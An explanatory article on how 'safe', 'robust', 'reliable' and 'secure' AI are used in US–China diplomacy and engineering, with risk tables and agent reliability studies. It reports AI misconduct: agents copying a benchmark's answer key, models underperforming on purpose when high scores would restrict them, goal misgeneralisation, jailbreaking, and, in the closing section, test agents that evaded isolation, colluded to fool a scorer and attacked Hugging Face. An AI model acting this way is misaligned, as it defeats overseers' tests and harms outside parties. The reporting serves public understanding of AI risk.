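# "Robust" and "reliable" AI as alternatives to "AI safety" in international technical dialogue

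## What is the dispute over the words "safe", "robust" and "reliable" AI?

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The phrase gained diplomatic standing in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the United States and China joined the same declaration. Much of the official vocabulary has since changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how the focus of the summits moved from "safety" in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris, and then to the spread of AI and economic development in New Delhi. Some official texts now describe the goal as robust, reliable, secure or trustworthy AI, while others refer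 to measurement and evaluation.

People who follow these talks disagree about whether it matters if AI is called "robust" and "reliable" instead of "safe". Some think that technical vocabulary makes it easier for rival countries to work together. Others suspect that when participants stop using the word "safety", they also stop discussing the worst dangers.

### The terms

The words overlap in everyday English, but engineers use several of them more strictly. A chatbot that gives patients medical advice illustrates the differences.

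| Term | Meaning | The medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistently a system performs its specified function, without failure, under stated conditions and over a stated time | It gives the correct dose of a common drug to every patient who asks in the ordinary way, month after month |
| Robustness | How well a system keeps up its performance when inputs or conditions change, including when someone changes them on purpose | It still gives the correct dose when a patient misspells the drug or tries to trick it |
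| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm; in "AI safety", also the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI | Patients and bystanders run no unacceptable risk from it, whatever the source of the danger |
| Security | Protection against deliberate attack or misuse; in government texts it can also mean national security | An intruder cannot alter its drug tables |
| Trustworthy AI | A broad official term for AI with several desired properties, usually including reliability, safety, security, transparency and fairness | A health ministry wants correct doses, protected records and equal treatment of patients, all in one product |
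| Specification | The statement of what a system should do, against which engineers judge its reliability | "Answer questions about doses; send emergencies to a doctor" |
| Misalignment | A system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend | Training on patients' ratings has produced a chatbot that reassures people when it should warn them |
| Misuse | A person using a working AI system to cause harm | A poisoner asks for a lethal dose and gets an accurate answer |
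| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | Staff order it to stop issuing prescriptions, it carries on, and they cannot shut it down |

Much of the later argument turns on the specification. If its authors forgot to mention drug interactions, the chatbot can meet the specification every time and still hurt people. Engineers would call it reliable, and the patients' families would not call it safe. (The formal definitions, which differ from one standard to another, come in the next section.)

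Framing is the choice of words that presents a problem as a particular kind and so suggests who should deal with it and how. For example, if a chatbot gives a wrong dose and the hospital calls the error a reliability failure, the chatbot's engineers will expect to fix it. If the hospital calls the same error a safety failure, the medicines regulator has grounds to intervene, and if it calls it a security failure, the police may want the server logs.

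Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. A Chinese label calling the chatbot *anquan* could mean that it will not harm patients, that nobody can hack it, or both, and an English translator has to choose.

### Where the words get negotiated

The dispute is most visible in summit declarations, where diplomats need adjectives that every signing government can tolerate. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, count the United States, China and 27 other signatories to the Bletchley text. One sentence in that text groups intentional misuse under safety with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that covers misalignment and something close to loss of control. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 instead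 used the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI".

Official talks between governments (Track I) usually leave each side free to publish its own account. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) covers the first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. It reports that the US government described an exchange on AI safety and risk management and said it had complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese government said it had rebuked the US over restrictions on Chinese AI. In September 2026, the two governments announced a new dialogue under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are otherwise almost identical. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House had said that the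 leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, counts 12 of them between China and the West, ChinaTalk reports. One of the longest-running is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, and that each side released three reports on terminology alone. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they could understand one another, so they wrote a glossary, published in August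 2024 (Brookings, 2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was also about "understanding why we define things differently". One reason for holding such dialogues, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), is that they can take up a subject before governments have a settled position on it.

Standards bodies turn words into requirements. Their drafts get little press, but an edit to one can matter more to a developer than the title of a summit. In China, a committee called TC260 writes national cybersecurity standards. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that in 2024 TC260's updated AI safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft omitted this. In the United States, a draft federal bill would have CAISI represent the country in international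 standards bodies, according to the Cato Institute.

The last venue is the network of government institutes that test advanced AI models and compare their methods. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* made the change public.

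### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The Bletchley Park summit took place in November 2023. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI (March), the US and China held talks in Geneva and Seoul hosted a summit (both May), a US House committee voted on the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (September), and the institute network was founded (November). In 2025, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit and the UK AI Security Institute took its new name (February), CAISI took its new name and the G7 issued its Statement on AI for Prosperity (June), and the network took its new name (December). In 2026, New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit (February) and the network met in Seoul (July). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year, in Beijing (May), Washington (September) and Shenzhen (19 November), a sequence that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even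 as trade, tech disputes linger* sets out.

### Four things a change of wording may touch

The first is an institution's name. When Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, tied the change to national security in a statement to Axios (2025). US officials said CAISI's name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

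The wording of an agreement can change even when no institution changes its name. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety".

A research agenda is a list of technical questions that several parties agree to work on. For the medical chatbot, it might include how to test advice in twenty languages or how to find out whether the system conceals its errors. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected the new dialogue with China to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command, and a direct channel for serious incidents. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for the two countries to "ensure that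 AI remains under human control", according to a report from China's state news agency carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Human control is thus a subject for the dialogue, although neither of the dialogue's names contains the word "safety". Vocabulary can also be an agenda item. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 specialists, listed harmonised terminology among the field's tasks, though not among the ten most important.

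The fourth thing is the institutes' work itself, which includes the tests they run, the methods they share and the guidance they publish. The network's first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared after the renaming. It covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capability, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains.

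These levels can change independently. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have replaced "Safety" with "Reliability" in the American institute's title, yet the official summary in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) says the new centre would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, later told a hearing that the old institute and CAISI had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk. The British announcement also said that the work would stay the same, although Tech Brew (2025) relays Politico's finding that the institute's own language had changed in several places. Assurances from people who made or favour a change are weak evidence about the work, and a published or cancelled test is better evidence. The later sections therefore judge each claimed effect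 at its own level (name, text, agenda or work) and do not treat a change at one level as proof of a change at another.

### Two opposing suspicions

Those who welcome "robust and reliable" tend to distrust the word "safety", which they see as a partisan label that may commit governments to regulation. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Tech Policy Press on the creation of CAISI, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The word "reliable" has less of this political history. Health ministries in Nairobi and Washington can both want a chatbot that gives the right dose, whatever they think about superintelligence, and they can check the result with the same test. Brookings observes that testing for reliability against known capabilities is "a more tractable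 starting point" than probing for unknown ones, and adds that much of the world fears being excluded by regulatory barriers or by systems that do not fit its needs. That supports starting with reliability tests, but it does not establish that the word "reliable" brings in countries that "safety" would have kept out.

Others suspect that people are comfortable with the engineering words because they leave out what frightens people most. The poisoner's chatbot works exactly as built. A system that escapes its operators' control may also be very consistent and very hard to disrupt, and so count as "reliable" and "robust". On this view, governments that agree to make AI reliable have agreed to make it work, and have put off the question of what happens when it works for the wrong person or towards the wrong end. The Center for AI Policy saw the British renaming as a "potentially dangerous narrowing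 of focus", and Carvao (2025) wrote of the American one that in governing AI "language is never neutral". Both were objecting to "security" or "standards", so their warnings apply to "reliable" only by analogy.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) complicates the second camp's position by arguing that specialists already mistake AI safety for the reliability of models. If that is right, an agreement can keep the word "safety" and still leave out most of what this camp wants the word to cover. The underlying disagreement between the two camps is whether governments that come together over reliability will go on to test for misuse and loss of control.

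### Reading a preference from texts

Hardly anyone in government has said outright that "reliable" or "robust" is a better word than "safe". In his remark, Vance rejected one term without recommending another. Britain chose "security", and the institute network chose "measurement".

The AI Advancement and Reliability Act came closest to openly replacing "safety" with "reliability". Representative Zoe Lofgren, who co-sponsored the bill, said she was "disappointed" by the new name, FedScoop reported, though she also called the bill strong and thought its funding far too low. According to DLA Piper (2024), it was the only bill before the committee that day to cause dissension. The title did not stop AI safety advocates from supporting it. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the bill five months before warning about the British institute's new name.

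The word "safety" is also still in use. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua titled her 2026 essay "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes an American official who spoke of combining the most innovation with "the highest level of safety".

So an outsider who wants to know which term a government prefers must usually infer it from which words its documents put in the title, leave for a sub-clause or omit. This method is fallible, because a word may be missing due to a deliberate refusal, a last-minute compromise, a translator's habit or a different subject. The G7 text without "safety", for example, was a statement about prosperity.

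## What do reliability, robustness and safety mean in engineering?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write much of the international vocabulary that engineers use. Their joint glossary for computer systems, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines all three words separately. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness means keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances, which are much the same senses as those given above. Safety is the property of not leading, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers people, property or the environment. The glossary covers reliability from both a systems and a cybersecurity perspective, according to the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Trustworthiness*, so even there the word has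 more than one sense.

ISO/IEC (2014), the third edition of a guide for committees that put safety requirements into standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. IEC's dictionary entry *risk* (2013) repeats the guide's definition of risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Neither definition fixes how much risk is tolerable, so someone has to judge that separately from estimating the risk. In a note on electrical energy storage, IEC advises engineers to do this case by case, and treats safety as a balance of factors, including non-technical ones such as human behaviour.

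### The three ideas in symbols

Reliability is a probability. If T is the moment when a system first fails, its reliability at time t is the chance that it is still working then:

R(t) = P(T > t)

Suppose a pump fails on average once every 10,000 hours, and its failure rate doesn't change with age. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then R(t) = e^(−t/10,000), which is about 90% for 1,000 hours.

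Software does not wear out, so people who test AI often count steps or requests instead of hours. If a system gets each of a task's k steps right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is pᵏ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and reaching 99% requires an error rate of no more than about one in 10,000 steps. This is why a model that seems nearly perfect in a short conversation can be unreliable as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. However, independence is a strong assumption. An agent may notice and repair a mistake, or make most of its errors in a few tasks that it has misunderstood, and in both cases pᵏ underestimates how often it succeeds.

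Robustness needs a list before it can have a number. Engineers state which changes the system should cope with (every misspelling of up to two letters, for example) and then look for the change that does the most damage. Call the set of permitted changes Δ and a single change δ. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Developers who want a robust model look for the settings θ that make the worst case as mild as possible:

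min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, and E is the average over ordinary inputs. The "max" stands for an opponent who picks the most harmful change to each input, and the "min" for the developer's answer to that opponent. Sometimes the whole mix of inputs shifts, as when a hospital's chatbot begins to serve many more children. The opponent then picks a data distribution Q from a stated set U:

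min over θ of max over Q in U of E under Q [ L(θ, x, y) ]

A system's worst-case score can be much lower than its average score. Suppose a chatbot is asked 1,000 questions about doses, each in 20 wordings, and gets 98% of the 20,000 versions right. If its 400 errors fall on 100 of the questions, then one question in ten has at least one wording that produces a wrong dose, and the worst-case score is 90%.

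Safety starts from a list of possible harms. Each has a probability p and a severity s, and the system is safe enough if

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … ≤ the tolerable level

A common shortcut for calculating risk is to multiply the probability of harm by its severity, as Keyence's *Risk and Safety* explains for factory engineers. By this method, a one-in-ten chance of one unit of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 units are equal risks. But the standard definition of risk requires only a "combination" of probability and severity, so regulators do not have to treat a rare disaster like a frequent minor harm. US aviation authorities set a separate target for the worst outcomes, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as an example of how older industries handle rare disasters.

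### Two systems and a million requests

The more reliable of two AI systems can be the less safe one. For example, two systems might each receive the same 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, such as a request for help poisoning someone. System A completes 99.9% of the requests, including all the dangerous ones. System B completes 95% and refuses all 100 dangerous ones.

| | System A | System B |
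|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests completed (of 999,900) | 998,900 | 950,000 |
| Dangerous requests completed (of 100) | 100 | 0 |
| Completion rate | 99.9% | 95% |
| Success rate if refusing a dangerous request counts as success | 99.89% | 95.01% |
| Success rate on dangerous requests alone | 0% | 100% |

By completion rate, A is the more reliable system. B is safer, provided that its 49,900 failures on harmless requests do little damage. (In a hospital they might do a good deal, if some of those patients needed an urgent answer.)

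If the specification requires both systems to refuse dangerous requests but counts every request equally, the conflict between reliability and safety barely changes. A's reliability drops only from 99.9% to 99.89%, still well above B's, because just one request in 10,000 is dangerous. To resolve the conflict, the specification could make refusal an absolute condition, so that a single completed dangerous request means the whole system has failed. A would then fail and B would pass, making the more reliable system also the safer one. Alternatively, the specification could weight each kind of error, and B would come out ahead once a completed dangerous request counted as more than 489 times as bad as a failed harmless one.

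The people who write the specification choose that 489, and no test can produce it or show whether the right number is 50 or 50,000. An argument over whether to call a system "reliable" or "safe" can therefore become an argument over who writes the specification. A developer writing it for paying customers may care most about the 49,900 disappointed users, while a health ministry may think first of the poisoner's victims, who are not customers.

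### Leveson's case for keeping reliability and safety apart

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she lists the belief that reliable systems are safe among the misconceptions that hold her field back and sometimes lead to deaths. She compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, and the shooter fires it in the same way, but the second shot is far more dangerous. Safety depends on the surroundings as well as the device, so in her view nobody can establish that software is safe by examining it in isolation.

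The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, ended in the kind of accident Leveson has in mind. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, where, she notes, it was perfectly safe. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and one number in the software became too large for the space set aside for it. The navigation unit shut down, as specified for such an error. The backup unit, running the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the unit's error report as flight data and steered hard to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. No part had worn out or malfunctioned beforehand, and the navigation units had followed instructions that suited Ariane 4.

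Leveson argues that measuring the reliability of the whole system, rather than of its parts, does not establish safety either. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals for years while poisoning the land around it. Most dangerous systems have a mission and limits on how they may carry it out, and achieving the mission does not prove that they stay within the limits.

She also reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen happened because programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. The flaws were in the requirements, so testing would not have caught them, since a test can only compare software with its requirements. These are one expert's cases, not a random sample. They are good evidence about where software accidents begin, but they cannot show how often reliable systems also run safely, because they leave out systems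 that had no accidents.

Leveson gives reliability some role in safety. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), she treated reliability engineering as one of three general approaches to safety and asked which industries each one suits. In the later column, she accepts that adding up component failure rates once came close to a real safety assessment, when systems were simple and made only of hardware. She criticises engineers for continuing to do this after software and human judgement had become part of nearly every system.

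A defender of reliability can reply that all these cases involve bad specifications. If the chemical plant's owners had specified "make chemicals and keep the river clean", fouling the river would have counted as a failure, and the plant would not have been called reliable. On this view, a complete specification would include safety, so a system that reliably met it would be safe by definition.

The reply is logically sound, and Leveson partly agrees with it, since her own remedy is to focus on writing safety requirements. But she doubts that anyone can know when the requirements are complete. She writes that checking them against a higher-level description "only shifts the problem", because engineers cannot write down hazards they have not thought of.

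A complete specification is especially hard to write for AI. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical definition of reliability needs an agreed idea of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It can meet websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its behaviour can change as the software and users around it change. Engineers specifying a railway signal can hope to think of nearly everything, but those specifying a general-purpose assistant cannot, and they may leave out misuse and misalignment. Reliability could therefore include safety in principle, but in practice it covers only the harms that someone thought of and had the authority to write into the specification.

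### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured what they could by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

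Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. The researchers took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of dangerous machines.

| Dimension | What the Princeton team measured |
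|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or users reword the task |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. They intended this, because they wanted to separate reliability from ability. Under the classical R(t), a system that always fails has a reliability of zero. The researchers call their approach a working operationalisation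 and do not claim to have redefined reliability.

They mainly found that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both sets of tasks, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because even a poor agent can score well if it fails consistently and expects to fail. Comparing models over time on one set of tasks is more informative. Reliability on τ-bench improved moderately, but on GAIA two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

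Safety is one of the four dimensions of reliability, but the overall reliability score is the average of the other three. The researchers left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, such as those of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Systems A and B illustrate the problem, since 100 dangerous answers among a million requests would barely change an average. The researchers prefer to treat any decline in safety as a breach of a fixed limit.

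OpenAI's models illustrate the separation. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the airline tasks, with a reliability of 0.81 and a safety score of 0.968, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The corresponding page for its successor, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives 79.5%, 0.89 and 0.962. Accuracy and reliability rose, and safety did not. (The fall in safety is too small, on 26 tasks, to count as a real decline.)

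The score of 0.962 also shows how the definition of risk is used in a calculation. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of cases, and the average severity of those cases was 0.6, on a scale where a low-severity breach counts as 0.25 and a high-severity breach as 1. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.038, and subtracting that from 1 gives the score. An airline would still have to decide whether it could tolerate broken rules in about one in sixteen conversations.

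The researchers use "safety" narrowly, to mean the severity of the harm an agent does while trying to carry out a legitimate task. They did not test deliberate attacks or whether the agents' goals match human values. They warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration and still pursue goals its user never intended. They also relied on another AI model to judge which rules an agent had broken, which they acknowledge introduces its own reliability problem.

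The project also had a specification problem. While checking its GAIA tests, the team found that agents could access the answer key, stored in a file alongside the task, and that many had gone straight to websites hosting a copy. The team wanted to know whether agents could work out the answers, but the scoring gave credit for any correct answer, so an agent that copied the key every time would have looked very reliable. The researchers blocked these routes before publishing their final results.

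### Why robustness is often necessary for safety but never enough

System B refused all 100 dangerous requests, but perhaps only because of how people had phrased them. If a poisoner can get an answer by rewording the question, B's refusals offer little protection. A safe system must therefore be robust, meaning that it keeps behaving safely under the changes it will meet in use.

Attackers make the requirement much stricter. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain that people who study accidents usually work with probabilities, while people who study attacks assume the worst case. An attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can cause it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million times. A system that is safe enough with honest users might therefore be unsafe with a single hostile one, even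 if its average performance stays the same. Qi and colleagues add that a safeguard that isn't robust against attack may still prevent many accidents.

The Princeton robustness figures measure how well agents handle accidental changes. They compare an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy, averaged over all the tasks, and no search was made for the most damaging change. GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.97 on the airline tasks is therefore no evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. Most of the agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. Harmless rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search.

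Some systems are safe without being robust. A railway signal that turns red whenever its power fails is easy to disable and will delay many trains, but it is safe because the trains stop. Nuclear plants and other dangerous installations use the same principle, falling back to a limited mode when conditions become too uncertain. This works where doing nothing is harmless, but it would not help an aircraft in flight or a patient who needs an answer within minutes.

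Robustness does not guarantee safety, because it preserves whatever behaviour a system already has. If system A answers the poisoner's question in every language, despite any misspelling or network fault, it is more robust than a version that sometimes breaks down, and more dangerous. Specialists do not always distinguish robustness from safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, groups "Safety and Robustness" as a single dimension. This is convenient when the behaviour in question is a refusal to do harm, since making the refusal more robust also makes the system safer. But more robustness would make an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal harder to stop.

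## Which AI risks does each term cover, and which does it leave out?

A declaration that promises reliable AI covers some risks and omits others. Working out which ones requires a list of risks that governments on several sides already recognise, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides one. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, into three groups.

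| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, fraud and other criminal content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; effects on human autonomy |

Reliability is one of eight categories in the list of risks. It covers chatbots that invent court precedents, get sums wrong or misread a picture when the lighting changes. It also covers an agent that sends a user's private photo to an outside tool, and groups of agents that interfere with each other or collude. The list omits robustness and security because they are protections rather than risks.

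Reliability is in the same group as loss of control, and the two are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues describe reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and a malfunction as a failure to do so. By that standard, a system that escapes its operators' control is also unreliable. They distinguish the two by severity. Loss of control, as they define it, would require systems far more capable than those they studied to use their abilities to undermine oversight, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not yet cause it.

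### The risks set against the four words

The ratings below follow from the definitions given earlier, and no standards body has issued them. They apply to a system whose specification requires it to do a task well for ordinary customers and lists no forbidden harms.

| Risk | Reliable | Robust | Secure | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended errors | Covered: the system fails at its specified task | Partly: only if a change in inputs or conditions caused the error | Not covered: nobody attacked | Covered: errors can hurt people |
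| Attacks on an AI system | Partly: only if the stated conditions include attacks | Covered: the changes may be deliberate | Covered: this is the core of the term | Covered: the harm counts, whoever caused it |
| Misuse | Not covered: the system does what its user asks | Partly: it protects a refusal that already exists | Covered, though some technical definitions stop at attacks on the system itself | Covered: victims count as well as users |
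| Misalignment and loss of control | Partly: visible only when the wrong aim spoils the task | Partly: new conditions may expose a wrong aim | Partly: barriers can contain a system without correcting its aim | Covered: the source of the harm does not matter |
| Job losses | Not covered: better AI can replace more work | Not covered: the same holds | Not covered: there is no attacker | Partly: many definitions count only misuse and malfunction |
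| Weaker human autonomy | Not covered: dependable AI may invite dependence | Not covered: the same holds | Not covered: there is no attacker | Partly: as with job losses |

"Safe" covers the most risks because it classifies events by their outcome. Engineering terms such as "robust" and "reliable" classify events by their cause, so the same kind of injury can fall under one term, another, or none.

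### A wrong dose, an altered sign, a weapon and a lost job

Suppose a chatbot tells a father to give his daughter twice the right dose of a medicine. This may be a failure of reliability (it made a plain error), robustness (a misspelt drug name confused it) or security (an intruder planted the figure). But if its specification told it to quote the adult dose to everyone, the chatbot did what its designers asked and none of the three terms applies, even though the child is in the same danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

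If a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's image classifier reads it as a speed limit sign, the misreading is a robustness failure. It is also a security failure, although the vandal never touched the car's computer. Qi and colleagues explain that security protects the system from outsiders, while safety protects the outside world from the system, and that security breaches often lead to safety harms. Here the attack on the classifier puts pedestrians at risk, so safety covers it too. If snow had hidden the sign instead, a resulting crash would have been a failure of robustness and safety but not of security. Reliability may leave out both cases, since a manufacturer that had promised good performance on clean signs in daylight could say it had kept that promise.

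The engineering terms "robust" and "reliable" have the most trouble covering a competent model that helps someone build a weapon because, as with the poisoner's chatbot, nothing has malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They add that it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. Concern has grown since. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert consensus, reached in London in April 2026, that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

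Security covers the use of AI to build weapons only if the term includes misuse. Many models refuse dangerous requests, and users try to get around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Critics of this research have pointed out that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb tends to be naive and useless. Qi and colleagues reply that security specialists consider a broken guardrail a failure even if the advice is poor, and that learning to defend guardrails now will matter more as models improve. This argument applies only to models that have guardrails. If the developer never trained the model to refuse, a user can get help building a weapon without breaking any protection, and an audit that looks only for broken protections will miss this misuse.

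None of the engineering terms covers job losses caused by AI that works well, such as when a company replaces its junior copywriters with a dependable program. The evidence Bengio and colleagues had gathered by December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Even "safe" may not cover these losses, because their glossary describes a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and the losses result from neither. They nevertheless devoted a section to the labour market.

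### A skilled agent with the wrong aim

An AI system can learn the wrong aim even when its developers reward exactly the behaviour they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still find its way through the new levels, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location. This failure, in which a system's skills carry over to a new setting but the intended aim does not, is called goal misgeneralisation.

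Training could not have revealed the problem. Let R(s) be the score that the intended aim ("get the coin") earns in situation s, and R′(s) the score for the unintended one ("go to that spot"). While the coin stayed put,

R(s) = R′(s) for every s in training

so the scores gave no way of telling the aims apart. The difference appears only in situations that training left out.

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment on misspecification, a system trained on people's ratings of its answers became better at convincing them that it was right, without being right more often. A better measure of success would help in that case but not in the coin example, where the measure was already correct.

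Whether a robustness test reveals the coin-seeker's wrong aim depends on what the tester counts. Suppose the agent reaches the old spot without mishap in 990 of 1,000 new levels and happens to pick up the coin in 10. The tester will report 99% success if they count safe arrivals, but 1% if they count coins. People usually worry that a system will become less competent in unfamiliar conditions, which tends to be noticeable. This agent remains just as capable, and in a more powerful system that capability would make the wrong aim dangerous.

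Developers can vary the training, for instance by moving the coin, to remove the ambiguities they have thought of. Testing afterwards has become less dependable because models more often recognise that they are being tested. In some experiments, according to Bengio and colleagues, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their use. The table's "partly" for "robust" on misalignment therefore depends on tests that a capable system may recognise as tests.

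### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

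OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They worked together to try to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked.

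On the broad definition, this was a reliability failure, since the agents did not do what OpenAI intended. An ordinary defect also helped to start it. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. But the agents would have scored well on a measure of consistency alone. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

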